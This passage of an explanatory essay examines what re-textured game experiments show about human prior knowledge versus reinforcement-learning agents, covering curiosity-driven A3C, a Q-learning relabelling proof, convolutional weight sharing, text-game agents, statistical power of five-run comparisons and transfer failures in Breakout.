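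The abilities in one ranking also correspond only loosely to those in the other. An infant who expects an object to move as a whole may not treat every distinct object as a place to explore in a game. Avoiding a cliff on foot is a different skill from spotting a platform among random textures.

Within their first year, infants begin to expect unsupported things to fall, yet rotating the game so that things fell sideways raised completion times only to about 3 minutes. This doesn't directly contradict Dubey and colleagues' ranking, which covers only object priors. But it suggests that how much losing a prior slows players also depends on how quickly they can learn a replacement. A player can learn the new direction of gravity from one fall, but a player without the similarity prior has to test each platform separately.

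The claim that general priors matter a great deal has much better support than the claim about age. A fairer test of the age ordering would mask each prior separately in many games, or compare children who have developed the relevant ability with children who haven't.

### When priors mislead

Prior knowledge can also stop people from searching where they should. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space around them. The thirty people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that pressed buttons at random earned almost four times as much reward on average over 30 runs, because it wandered into the hidden rewards before reaching the princess.

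Because the designers built this game to make a sensible assumption fail, it doesn't show how often priors mislead people in ordinary games. The random agent hadn't learned anything, either. People might also have explored more if they had known there were other rewards to find, or had played enough rounds to become curious. But the result does show that the prior that speeds up play in an ordinary game can also make a player stop searching too early.

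Similarly, in the reversed-semantics version of the larger game, misleading pictures slowed players more than plain blocks did. Bad advice can also slow players down. In one of the games that Colas and colleagues used, a player who had been wrongly warned about harmless green blocks never touched them in the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times on average in the same number of attempts.

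People can drop a mistaken assumption if the game gives them evidence against it. In 37 of the 144 runs that Liu and colleagues recorded, players compared something in the abstract games to something they knew from elsewhere. One took an object for a teleporting pipe like those in the *Mario* games, tried to use it, and gave up the idea when it didn't work. In the hidden-reward game, people got no such evidence, because reaching the princess ended the game as they expected.

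## Why did the agent learn the altered versions about as fast?

The agent learned the altered versions about as fast mainly because it had no knowledge of keys or ladders to begin with. People did, and the new pictures kept them from using it. This doesn't explain why the agent needed nearly twice as long on the version without visual similarity, so a full explanation has to start with how the agent learns.

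### The agent and its curiosity bonus

The agent combines a general learning method, A3C, with a curiosity bonus. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, which turns the current picture into a probability for each action. The critic estimates the value *V* of the current situation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Later rewards count for less, because their weight is multiplied by a discount factor γ at each step.

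After a few steps, the method compares what happened with the critic's earlier estimate. Over *k* steps, the difference is the advantage:

*advantage = r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + … + γ<sup>k−1</sup>r<sub>t+k−1</sub> + γ<sup>k</sup>V(s<sub>t+k</sub>) − V(s<sub>t</sub>)*

Suppose the critic's estimate was 0.2, but the rewards plus the estimate for the new situation come to 0.5. The advantage is the difference, 0.3, so training makes the chosen action more likely. If the advantage were negative, training would make the action less likely.

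Until the robot first reaches the princess, every reward is 0. The critic's estimates and the advantages both settle near 0, so training can't favour the moves that brought the robot closer to her.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, added a second reward that the agent computes for itself. It is large when the agent predicts the result of its own action badly. The calculation has three parts:

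1. An encoder network turns each picture into a short list of numbers, its features *f*.
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive pictures and predicts which action the agent took between them. Training the encoder on this task makes it keep whatever reveals the agent's actions, such as the figure's position.
3. A forward model takes the current features and the chosen action and predicts the next features, *f̂*.

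The bonus is the forward model's squared error, multiplied by half of a scaling factor η:

*bonus<sub>t</sub> = (η ÷ 2) × ‖f̂<sub>t+1</sub> − f<sub>t+1</sub>‖²*

For example, suppose there are only two features. The forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5), and the next picture gives (0.6, 0.2). The squared differences are 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.25, so with η = 1 the bonus is 0.125.

A3C then maximises the sum of the bonus and the game's own reward. Once the robot has climbed a ladder many times, the forward model predicts the outcome well and the bonus there shrinks. The policy shifts towards places where the predictions still fail, which can eventually lead the robot to the princess.

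Pathak and colleagues predicted features instead of pixels because some pixels are unpredictable for reasons that don't matter. In their example, an agent that predicts pixels would keep earning a bonus forever from leaves moving in a breeze. In one test, they used a 3D maze based on *Doom* and filled 40% of the picture with random noise. The agent that predicted features still got a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse.

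They also varied how far the agent started from the goal of the maze. From 270 steps away, the curious agent always learned to reach the goal, but plain A3C never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent got a perfect score in 66% of runs, while neither plain A3C nor the version that predicted pixels succeeded. This is consistent with the 2018 study, where A3C also failed without the bonus.

The agent's bonus depends on what it has not yet learned to predict, which at the start is nearly everything, whatever the textures. Nothing in the design is specific to keys, ladders or princesses.

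### Replacing every picture with another

A simpler learner allows an exact argument. Q-learning, in its basic form, keeps a table with one number for each combination of a picture *o* and an action *a*. The number *Q(o, a)* estimates the total future reward after taking that action in response to that picture. After each move, the learner shifts one entry towards a target:

*Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α × [r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]*

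Here *r* is the reward, *o′* is the next picture, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. The term with "max" is the highest entry in the row for the next picture.

Now take two copies of a game with the same dynamics and reward. In the second copy, somebody has replaced every picture *o* with a different picture *g(o)*, one-for-one. A separate Q-learner plays each copy. Both start with every entry at 0, and both use the same random numbers whenever they choose an action at random. Then the two games are always in the same state, and the entry for *g(o)* in the second table always equals the entry for *o* in the first. The proof is by induction:

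- **At the start,** both games are in the same state and every entry is 0, so the tables match.
- **At each move,** suppose the games are in the same state and the tables match so far. One learner looks up the row for *o* and the other looks up the row for *g(o)*. These rows contain the same numbers, so both learners choose the same action. The dynamics and reward are the same, so both games move to the same next state and give the same reward. Each learner then updates one entry using matching numbers, and the tables still match.

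The two learners therefore master their games after the same number of moves, so the slowdown ratio is exactly 1. Real experiments use different random numbers for each run, so individual learning times vary, but the expected time is the same for both versions.

We can show this in numbers by reducing the example room to three states. The figure is on the floor without the key, on the ledge with the key, or at the door with the key, where the game ends. Pressing up moves it from the floor to the ledge, and pressing right then moves it to the door for a reward of 1. P1 and P2 are the ordinary pictures of the floor and ledge states, and B1 and B2 are the pictures of those states with coloured blocks. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

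On the first attempt, the climb changes nothing, because its reward is 0 and so are all the entries for the next picture. The next two updates are:

1. The figure reaches the door, so *Q*(P2, right) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5.
2. On the second attempt, the figure climbs again, so *Q*(P1, up) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225.

The learner with the coloured blocks does the same calculations, which don't depend on what the pictures look like. It stores 0.5 under (B2, right) and 0.225 under (B1, up).

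For people, the proof fails at its first step, because their starting values for the two versions don't match. A person who sees a ladder in P1 already favours pressing up, as if that entry started well above 0. The column of red blocks in B1 gives them less reason to press up.

### When the swap is not one-for-one

The argument holds only if the re-texturing keeps different states visually distinct. If B1 and B2 were the same picture, the learner would have only one row for both states and couldn't learn to press up in one and right in the other.

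The condition applies to whole screens, not to single objects. In the version with hidden objects, decoy blocks look just like real objects but stay in place, so the whole screen can still show where the figure is and what has changed. Decoys therefore make it hard for a person to decide what to visit, but they need not slow an agent that learns with a table, because it uses each screen only as a label.

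The argument also requires that one picture not turn into several. If the background changed at random among ten patterns, the table would have up to ten rows for each state, and the learner would have to fill in each one separately. The game would still be solvable. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) studies problems in which a state can produce many observations, but each observation belongs to only one state. A learner can work out which observations belong together and then, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, treat the problem as a small table of hidden states. But sorting the observations takes extra experience, so the argument no longer guarantees equal learning times.

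Whether two screens differ also depends on what the agent receives. Pathak and colleagues converted every picture to greyscale and shrank it to 42 by 42 pixels before passing it to their agent. Dubey and colleagues used the published code for that agent. If they kept the greyscale conversion, the agent couldn't distinguish colours of equal brightness that people could tell apart. This doesn't seem to have slowed the agent much, since it learned three of the four altered versions about as fast as the original.

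### From tables to neural networks

A table treats any two pictures as unrelated. A neural network tends to give similar outputs for pictures with similar pixel values, so what it learns from one picture affects its response to others. New textures can change which pictures are similar, and this can change how fast the network learns.

The exact result still holds for some networks and some changes. In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a separate weight and adds up the results. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that certain transformations of the pictures do not change how such a network learns.

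A unit with weights (0.3, −0.2) outputs 0.3 for the two-pixel picture (1, 0). Swapping the two pixels in every picture turns this one into (0, 1), and a unit with weights (−0.2, 0.3) gives the same output. If the starting weights are independent random numbers from the same distribution, the two sets of weights are equally likely. The adjustment to each weight during training depends on the pixel it multiplies, so the adjustments swap too, and the outputs still match after each update. By induction, as with the table, a network that trains on the rearranged pictures is as likely to end up with any given behaviour as one that trains on the originals.

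The transformations this result covers depend on the training method. With ordinary gradient descent and starting weights drawn from a normal distribution, it covers every orthogonal transformation. These transformations preserve all distances and angles between pictures, treating each picture as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values. Pathak and colleagues used Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. For Adam, the result covers only rearranging the pixels and reversing the sign of their values.

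Li and colleagues proved this for networks that learn from labelled examples. The same reasoning extends to RL, because networks with matching outputs choose matching actions and so collect matching experience.

Real re-texturings seldom have this form. Replacing a key with a blue square can make some screens more similar and others less so. For example, if a white robot on a black background becomes a grey robot on a slightly darker grey background, moving the robot barely changes the pixel values. The network may then need more training to tell the positions apart, even though no two screens are identical. A fully connected network would therefore learn most re-textured games at roughly, but not exactly, the same speed as the original.

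### What convolution assumes

The agent in the 2018 study used a convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. The policy network that Pathak and colleagues describe has four such layers, each with 32 filters that cover 3 by 3 positions. A filter that learns to respond to the rungs of one ladder also responds to identical rungs anywhere on the screen. This design builds in the assumption that patches that look alike mean the same thing, much like the similarity prior in people.

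This assumption can greatly reduce the training a network needs when it is true. In one task that Li and colleagues analyse, a network sees a row of black pixels with two white ones and has to tell whether the white pixels are next to each other or one pixel apart. With 1,000 pixels in the row, a fully connected network trained by any of the usual methods needs at least 100 examples to bring its expected error rate down to a quarter. A convolutional network that fits nine examples gets the whole task right with 99% probability, however long the row is.

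Convolutional networks differ from fully connected ones in two ways: their filters cover small patches, and they share weights between positions. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) separates the two effects by adding a locally connected network, which also works on small patches but has separate weights for each. In the paper's task, a pattern of *d* numbers can appear in any of *k* patches. The number of examples the locally connected network needs grows at least in proportion to *k × d*, because it has to learn the pattern again in every patch. For the convolutional network, the number grows roughly in proportion to *k + d*.

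Weight sharing helps explain why the agent learned more slowly without visual similarity. When every platform and ladder has its own texture, what a filter learns from one ladder no longer applies to the next, so sharing weights helps much less, as Dubey and colleagues suggest.

The result for masked affordances supports their explanation. The background in that version is just as busy, but the agent did not slow down detectably, so a busier screen is unlikely to be the whole cause.

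However, the researchers did not test this explanation directly. One way to do so would be to train an agent with a locally connected network on both versions. It would probably learn the original more slowly than the convolutional agent, but if the explanation is right, it should lose much less when things of the same kind no longer look alike.

The curiosity bonus may also have contributed. Its encoder is convolutional too, so more varied textures could slow the forward model's learning and change where the agent explores. Pathak and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their pixel-predicting agent, which did poorly when it started in rooms with many different textures.

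The agent therefore did have a prior, a built-in assumption, and it learned more slowly when that assumption failed. The assumption still mostly held under the other three changes. A ladder made of red blocks serves the agent as well as an ordinary ladder, as long as the other ladders look the same.

A convolutional network may learn two versions at somewhat different speeds, because its filters may pick up some textures more easily than others. No theorem guarantees a slowdown ratio of exactly 1, so researchers have to measure it. The 2018 averages of five successful runs could easily miss a modest difference. Because they leave out failed runs, they also wouldn't show whether one version made training fail more often.

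The agent could learn both versions at exactly the same speed if the network received a separate map for each kind of object, with one map for the positions of ladders, another for keys, and so on. Swapping how the ladders and keys look would then only swap two maps. The starting weights for both maps come from the same distribution, so the argument for rearranged pixels applies again, even to a convolutional network.

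### Playing without the picture

If the agent uses the pictures only as labels for states, simpler labels should work at least as well. In *Human-level but not human-like* (2019), Dubey and colleagues gave a deep RL agent only its own location in a game that never changed, and it solved the game faster than it did with the full picture.

The relabelling argument helps to explain this. In an unchanging game, the figure's location determines almost everything about the current state. Coordinates are also much easier for a network to use than thousands of pixels, in which it first has to find the figure. The advantage of coordinates would probably disappear in a game with moving enemies, because the figure could be in the same place on screens that call for different actions.

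Dubey and colleagues attribute the result to the agent's lack of prior knowledge. The agent's smaller input could explain much of the result without reference to prior knowledge. The two explanations are compatible, because a learner that already knew how to interpret the picture would gain less from discarding it.

The human half of the study compared an unusable picture with no picture, and people did worse with the unusable one. The agent, however, did better with no picture than with even the normal one. Dubey and colleagues published these results in a one-paragraph abstract that gives no times, so the size of either effect is unclear.

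### Text games without readable text

Text adventure games offer a similar test with words instead of pictures. The game describes a situation, such as a living room with a rug, and the player types a command, such as "move rug". In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) asked how much an RL agent relies on the meaning of this text.

Their agent estimates a Q-value for each available command. Normally, it uses two trainable networks to turn the description and the command into lists of numbers. In the altered version, a hash function, a fixed rule for turning text into a number, selects a random list for each text. The same text always gets the same list, but changing a single word produces an unrelated one. The agent can therefore recognise a text it has seen before but gets no information about its meaning.

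Yao and colleagues trained both versions on 12 games, with three runs per game. They divided the final scores by the maximum possible score and averaged them across games. The agent with hash codes scored .25, and the agent with the text scored .21. The hash-code agent scored lower on only one game, *Zork I* (35.5 against 39.4), and scored almost twice as high on *Pentari* (51.9 against 26.5). Both agents played poorly, earning on average at most a quarter of the available points.

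The codes hid the meaning of the words, but they also removed the similarity between texts, so the relabelling argument for tables doesn't fully explain the result. Yao and colleagues suggest that fixed codes may make learning more stable. They also point out that a small difference in wording can matter a lot, such as the mention of a key object. The set-up also made memorising easy, because the agent practised and played on the same game and received a short list of valid commands. Renaming the objects in a planning problem can hurt a pretrained language model more, because it has already learned something about the original words.

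Yao and colleagues also tested a version that broke the condition for relabelling. They replaced each description with just the name of the current location, so a living room had the same description whether its trapdoor was open or closed. The average score fell to .12, so location alone was not enough here, unlike in the unchanging platform game.

*Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) later found that similarity between texts can matter a great deal. The study tested six games on which the earlier agent with hash codes had averaged .34. An agent that used both the text and a code for the game's true state scored .37. When the researchers removed the networks that process text and left only the code, the score fell to .22.

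The two agents without readable text used different kinds of codes. The 2021 agent had separate codes for the latest message, the player's possessions and the location, so two situations with the same possessions shared part of their codes. The other agent had a single code for the whole state, so even two situations that differed only in whether a window was open had nothing in common, as in a table. Gu and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to use similarities in the text when a game has very many possible states and commands.

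Yao and colleagues also tested whether what an agent learned from the text of *Zork I* would help it in *Zork III*. They kept the trained text networks fixed and retrained the rest of the agent for 10,000 steps. In *Zork I*, one agent had also practised working out a command from the descriptions before and after it, a task adapted from the inverse model of Pathak and colleagues. This agent scored about 1 point out of 7 in *Zork III*. The best agents trained from scratch there scored about 0.4, even after 100,000 steps.

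The agent with hash codes scored about 0.3 in the new game. Its codes contained nothing learned from *Zork I*, so it was in effect starting from scratch. The ordinary text agent scored even lower, possibly because its text networks had become too specialised in predicting rewards in *Zork I*. Readable text helped with the new game only when training had encouraged the agent to preserve the text's content. The evidence is limited to one pair of closely related games and a gain of less than one point.

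## Does equal learning speed show that the agent's knowledge is game-specific?

It doesn't, because equal learning speed is evidence about what an agent knew before training, and the claim is about what it knew afterwards. The argument is easy to make without noticing the difference:

1. The agent learned the re-textured versions as fast as the original.
2. So it used no general knowledge, such as what keys and ladders are for.
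3. So what it learned applies only to the game it practised on.

Popular accounts encourage this reading. MIT Technology Review lists what people know about frowning enemies, ladders and gravity, then adds that "a machine knows none of this". Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports the view of Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues that game-playing models become very good at one specific task. The article adds that small changes to a game can make such models fail, and cites the 4 million inputs that a curiosity-based agent needed to finish a game. That figure is good evidence that people learn new games faster, but it measures how long a new agent takes to learn, so it is not evidence of how a trained agent copes with a changed game.

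### Where the argument fails

The first premise is roughly right for three of the four altered versions of the small game, but the data don't show that the learning times were equal.

Equal learning speed does not show that an agent's knowledge is game-specific, because re-texturing can only reveal knowledge that it makes useless. Suppose an agent starts out knowing that unsupported things fall. This helps it just as much with coloured blocks as with ordinary pictures, since gravity is the same in both. It might master each version in 1 million actions instead of 4 million, and its slowdown ratio would still be 1. The 2018 agent had no such knowledge, but the evidence for that is its random starting weights, not its learning speed. It did have one general assumption, about visual similarity, and it learned more slowly when that assumption failed.

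People can also know things that a test fails to show. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how that ability shows up on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstands the question. Likewise, the people who played with coloured blocks still knew what keys are for, but they couldn't use that knowledge because of how the game looked.

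The third step fails completely because Dubey and colleagues trained a new agent on each version, so no agent could carry knowledge from one version to another. They measured the slowdown ratio but not retention or savings. They didn't measure transfer in people either, because each person could complete only one game.

### Two agents with the same learning speed

Two imagined agents show how little the slowdown ratio reveals about transfer. Both play the example room with the key and the door.

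The memoriser keeps a table of the best action for each picture. By the relabelling argument, it learns the ordinary room and the coloured blocks equally fast. The position agent receives a list from the game's software of where the figure, key, door and ladder are, and never receives a picture. The list is the same in both versions, so this agent also learns them equally fast.

Suppose each of two agents needs 4.0 million actions to learn either version from scratch, and then opens the door in 90% of its attempts, while random play succeeds in 10%. A researcher trains both agents on the ordinary room and then moves them to the coloured-block version.

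The memoriser has no entry for any of the new pictures, so it presses buttons at random and succeeds in 10% of its attempts. Its retention is (10 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 0. It then needs another 4.0 million actions to fill in the new entries, so its savings are also 0. The position agent receives the same lists as before, so it still succeeds in 90% of its attempts without further training.

| Agent | Slowdown ratio | Retention | Savings |
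|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A slowdown ratio of 1, meaning equal learning speed, is compatible with no transfer, full transfer or anything in between. When researchers later tested trained agents on changed graphics, the agents often lost much of their skill, but nobody could have predicted those losses from equal learning speeds.

Even the position agent, which transfers perfectly, may lack general knowledge. Its skill doesn't depend on the pictures, but it could still be specific to one room, because the agent may simply have memorised an action for each position of the figure. If somebody moved the key to another ledge, the agent might keep going to the old one.

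The location-only agent in the 2019 follow-up by Dubey and colleagues would have kept its full skill in any re-textured version, because new textures wouldn't have changed its input. Yet it would have done so even though nothing in that input distinguished a key from a ladder.

### Why the researchers ran the agent

Dubey and colleagues didn't run the agent to find out what it knew. They used it as a control for visual complexity. The control treats any slowdown as the sum of two costs:

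*extra learning time = cost of lost knowledge + cost of a harder picture*

A re-textured game can slow people down through lost knowledge or through the changed picture itself, and the size of each effect is unknown. The agent is assumed to lose no time from lost knowledge, so any extra time it needs must come from the picture. Because the agent did not slow down significantly in three versions, the researchers concluded that lost knowledge had slowed people down in those versions.

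The popular argument uses the same result as evidence that the agent had no general knowledge. One experiment can't establish both conclusions, because inferring that the agent has no priors requires assuming that the pictures are equally hard, and vice versa. The assumption that the agent has no priors is much safer, since its starting weights were random. The result itself supports the modest conclusion that the agent began with few priors of the kinds that the researchers masked.

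The version without visual similarity complicates the control. The agent learned more slowly there, and Dubey and colleagues blamed a lost prior more than a harder picture. For the other three versions, it would be unfair to object that the researchers would never have accepted a result as evidence for visual complexity. Convolution builds in no assumption about what keys or ladders look like, so if masking semantics had slowed the agent, a harder picture would have been the obvious explanation.

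### Is a picture that is hard for people also hard for a network?

The control also assumes that a picture people find hard to take in would be hard for the agent too. Research on crowding gives reason to doubt this. Crowding is the difficulty people have in recognising an object when other objects surround it, and it gets worse away from the centre of gaze. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* gives a common estimate that neighbours interfere if they are closer to the object than half its distance from the centre of gaze. For an object 10 degrees from the centre, that means neighbours within 5 degrees. In the version with hidden objects, blocks cover every space on the platforms, so a player may have to look straight at each block to tell it from the next.

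Lonnqvist (2019), in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, tested how clutter affects three types of convolutional network, using the same method as for people. Several hallmarks of human crowding, such as its dependence on how similar the neighbours are to the object, were absent, weaker or reversed in the networks. These networks recognised objects in images and didn't play games, so the study doesn't show which versions of the platform game people would find cluttered. But it undermines the assumption that a network's difficulties match a person's.

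Some pictures may be much harder for an agent than for a person. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaced the black backgrounds of Atari games with videos of driving cars, so that agents would have to pick out the game's objects and ignore the traffic. A person would probably learn to ignore it quickly, but the agent sees the same game state against many different backgrounds. In the 2018 study modelled on Montezuma's Revenge, the textures were fixed.

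Unequal test conditions can also distort comparisons between people and machines. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) found that a previously reported difference in object recognition disappeared when they made the conditions fairer. In the 2018 study, people played a larger game than the agent did. Their game had room for more decoys and more random texture, so the same kind of masking could add more clutter to it.

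The amount of practice differed even more. In the opening experiment, people needed about 3,500 more inputs with the new textures. If the agent also needed 3,500 extra inputs to get used to a busier picture, that would be less than 0.1% of its 4 million, too little to notice. The control can therefore detect visual difficulty that multiplies the learning time, but not a small fixed delay at the start. It also cannot detect the effects of boredom or fatigue, because a person who has searched a screen full of coloured blocks for several minutes may lose concentration, while the agent does not.

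A more direct control would give human players of the altered game a legend that identifies the key, the door and the dangerous blocks. If these players finished almost as fast as players of the original, missing knowledge would explain most of the slowdown. If they were still slow, the altered graphics would also be slowing them down.

*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) separated the effort of searching an image from the effort of making out small shapes. Two models that process images and text had to find a target letter in a crowded display, and the study measured their effort by the number of reasoning tokens they produced. It also blurred the letters while keeping the layout fixed. Both models found the target even when the letters were smears a few pixels wide. Sharp letters took at least as much effort as mildly blurred ones, so most of the effort seems to have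 gone into searching.

### What can five successful runs show?

Dubey and colleagues describe the agent as "unaffected" by three of the changes. Their evidence is a p-value above 0.05 and five successful runs per version.

Leaving out failed runs can hide a large difference. Suppose every run on the original game succeeds, but only half the runs on an altered version do, and successful runs take about 4 million steps on both. The averages for successful runs are equal. But if a researcher abandons each failing run after 10 million steps, each success on the altered version takes an average of 4 + 10 = 14 million steps in total, because there is on average one failure per success. The paper doesn't report how many runs failed.

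The p-value doesn't establish equality either. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that a result above 0.05 means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. There may still be a real effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, say that taking such a result to show there is no effect is one of the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature.

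Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two variants of a reinforcement learning algorithm on a simulated running task, with five runs each. The average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). They calculated that five runs had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size. With ten runs each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

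Statistical power is the chance of detecting a true difference. With five runs of each version, and learning times that vary from run to run with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ × √(2 ÷ 5) = 0.63σ. A t-test at the usual 5% level requires a difference of at least 2.31 standard errors, or about 1.46σ. If one version really takes 1σ longer to learn, the measured difference will usually be smaller than this, and the test will not detect it.

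Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated 10,000 experiments for each case:

| True difference | Power with 5 runs per group | Power with 10 runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 11% | 18% |
| 1σ | 28% | 56% |
| 2σ | 79% | 99% |

With five runs per group, the test reliably detects only differences of about two standard deviations or more. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 million steps. An agent that needed 5 million steps on an altered version instead of 4 million would be 25% slower, but the test would fail to detect this 72% of the time. It would usually detect the difference only if the agent needed about 2 million extra steps, a 50% slowdown.

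Three non-significant results are only slightly stronger evidence than one. If all three altered versions really took one standard deviation longer, three independent tests would all miss the difference 0.72³ = 37% of the time. The actual figure would be higher, because all three comparisons use the same runs on the original game.

The experiment is more informative about large effects. The smallest human slowdown ratio for these three changes was 2.4. A similar slowdown would have increased the agent's learning time from 4 million steps to 9.6 million, a difference of 5.6σ in this example, which the test would almost certainly have detected. Even if σ were 2 million, the test would rarely miss such a difference. Unless including the missing failures would change the result, the pictures probably didn't slow the agent nearly as much as they slowed people.

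Five runs can also produce differences that aren't real. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' results differed significantly (p = 0.0016). The agent took twice as long to learn without visual similarity, which is a large effect, but it also comes from five runs, and Dubey and colleagues report no p-value for it.

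### What would an equivalence test require?

No experiment can prove that two learning times are exactly equal. An equivalence test instead asks whether the difference is small enough not to matter. The researcher chooses a margin Δ in advance and tries to reject two possibilities, that the altered version is slower by at least Δ and that it is faster by at least Δ. With *M* for each version's average learning time and *n* runs per version, the two test statistics are:

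*t<sub>L</sub> = (M<sub>altered</sub> − M<sub>original</sub> + Δ) ÷ (σ√(2 ÷ n))*

*t<sub>U</sub> = (M<sub>altered</sub> − M<sub>original</sub> − Δ) ÷ (σ√(2 ÷ n))*

With five runs per version, the test succeeds only if *t<sub>L</sub>* is at least 1.86 and *t<sub>U</sub>* is at most −1.86. If σ is again 1 million steps and the two averages are identical, Δ must be at least 1.86 × 0.63 = 1.18 million steps. Even then, the test would show only that the learning times were within about 29% of each other.

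Lakens gives an approximate formula for the number of runs needed. For an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true difference is zero, it comes to:

*n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ (Δ ÷ σ)² ≈ 17.1 ÷ (Δ ÷ σ)²*

| Margin, if σ is 1 million steps | Share of 4 million | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 50% | about 5 |
| 1 million | 25% | about 18 |
| 0.4 million | 10% | about 108 |

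The right margin depends on the claim. A margin of 50% may be enough to argue that harder pictures can't explain a human slowdown of 2.4 or more, and five runs could be nearly adequate for that. A researcher would need a much narrower margin and perhaps a hundred runs to support the workshop abstract's statement that the agent's performance "does not change".

For the platform game, 108 runs of 4 million steps each would take 432 million steps per version. RL studies rarely include that many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on RL training of pretrained models, calculates that confirming an improvement of 2 percentage points would take about 99 runs per group at the variation it measured, and says that almost nobody runs a hundred. Dubey and colleagues' published code includes the four altered versions, so other researchers could rerun the comparison, count the failures and have people play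 the same games.

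## Does a trained agent keep its skill when only the picture changes?

A trained agent often loses its skill when only the picture changes, unless it has practised with varied pictures. Researchers have tested this by training agents on one version of a game and then running them on another, since how fast an agent learns from scratch doesn't show whether it would keep its skill. An agent can lose almost all of its skill even when every object in the game looks the same as before.

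### Breakout with something added

In the Atari game *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an A3C agent on the ordinary version until it scored about 300 points, which took 43 million frames. They then ran the agent on four versions with something added to the picture. The last column of the table gives its scores after a repair described below.

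| Added to the picture | Score with no further training | Score after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 302 | – |
| A brick-sized rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves between three positions | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left | 0 | 338 |

Even without subtracting the score from random play, retention is at most 3 ÷ 302, or about 0.01. These changes left the ball, paddle and bricks looking the same, so they are much milder than those in the 2018 study, which disguised the objects the player needed. The researchers expected a person to hardly notice the difference in difficulty, though they didn't test any people.

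Fine-tuning didn't help the agent. The researchers tried continuing to train the whole network, freezing some of its layers, and replacing others with random weights. Even in the best cases, fine-tuning took as long as training a new agent, so savings were about 0. With the rectangle, savings were negative. New agents reliably passed 300 points within 60 million frames, while agents that started from the trained network struggled to pass 200.

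Results from other games are more mixed. Tyo and Lipton, in *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, trained agents on three Atari games, copied the first two or four of their five layers into new networks, and trained those networks on the same game or another one. The copied layers made little difference in *Berzerk*, helped in *Krull* and hurt in *River Raid*. In *River Raid*, even layers from an agent that had mastered the same game left the new agent worse off than starting from scratch. The picture hadn't changed in that case, so low savings don't necessarily mean that an agent failed to cope with a new appearance, because a partly trained network can be a bad starting point even for the same game.

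### Translating the new pictures back

Gamrian and Goldberg's repair put a second network, a translator *G*, in front of the agent's policy, which they left unchanged. The translator turns each new picture *t* into one that looks like the original game, and the agent then chooses its action from π(*a* | *G*(*t*)).

The researchers trained the translator on pictures they collected by running untrained agents on both versions of the game. They didn't have matched pairs showing the same game state in both styles, which would have made training easy, so they used a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network produces pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones. The first network improves by producing pictures that the second can't distinguish from the original game.

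That alone isn't enough, because the translator could turn every new picture into the same convincing old one. The researchers therefore trained a second translator, *H*, in the opposite direction, and required each to undo the other:

*H(G(t)) ≈ t and G(H(s)) ≈ s*

Here *s* is a picture from the original game. A translator that loses the ball's position fails this test, because *H* can't put the ball back where it was. The test still doesn't guarantee a correct translation. If *G* mirrored every picture and *H* mirrored it back, the pair would pass, but the agent would move the paddle the wrong way. The researchers ran the agent with each version of the translator and kept the one that earned the best score.

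With the translator in place, the agent scored 300 to 362 on all four versions. The translator needed about 100,000 frames from each altered game, whereas a new agent would need tens of millions. The scores above 302 don't show that translation improved the agent's play, because picking the best-scoring translator favours lucky results.

The repair shows that the agent had kept its skill at control. The translator trained on pictures alone, with no actions or rewards, so it couldn't have learned where to move the paddle. That knowledge was still in the old network, but the network could use it only when it received pictures close enough to those it had trained on.

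If the agent recovers with translation, it hadn't lost its skill, and the trouble lay in how it processed the new picture. But recovery doesn't show that the skill is general. The memoriser from the earlier example, which stores one action for each picture, would also recover fully with a perfect translator. The *Breakout* agent was at least somewhat more flexible, because it played well even though its translator sometimes smudged or dropped bricks.

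### When translation falls short

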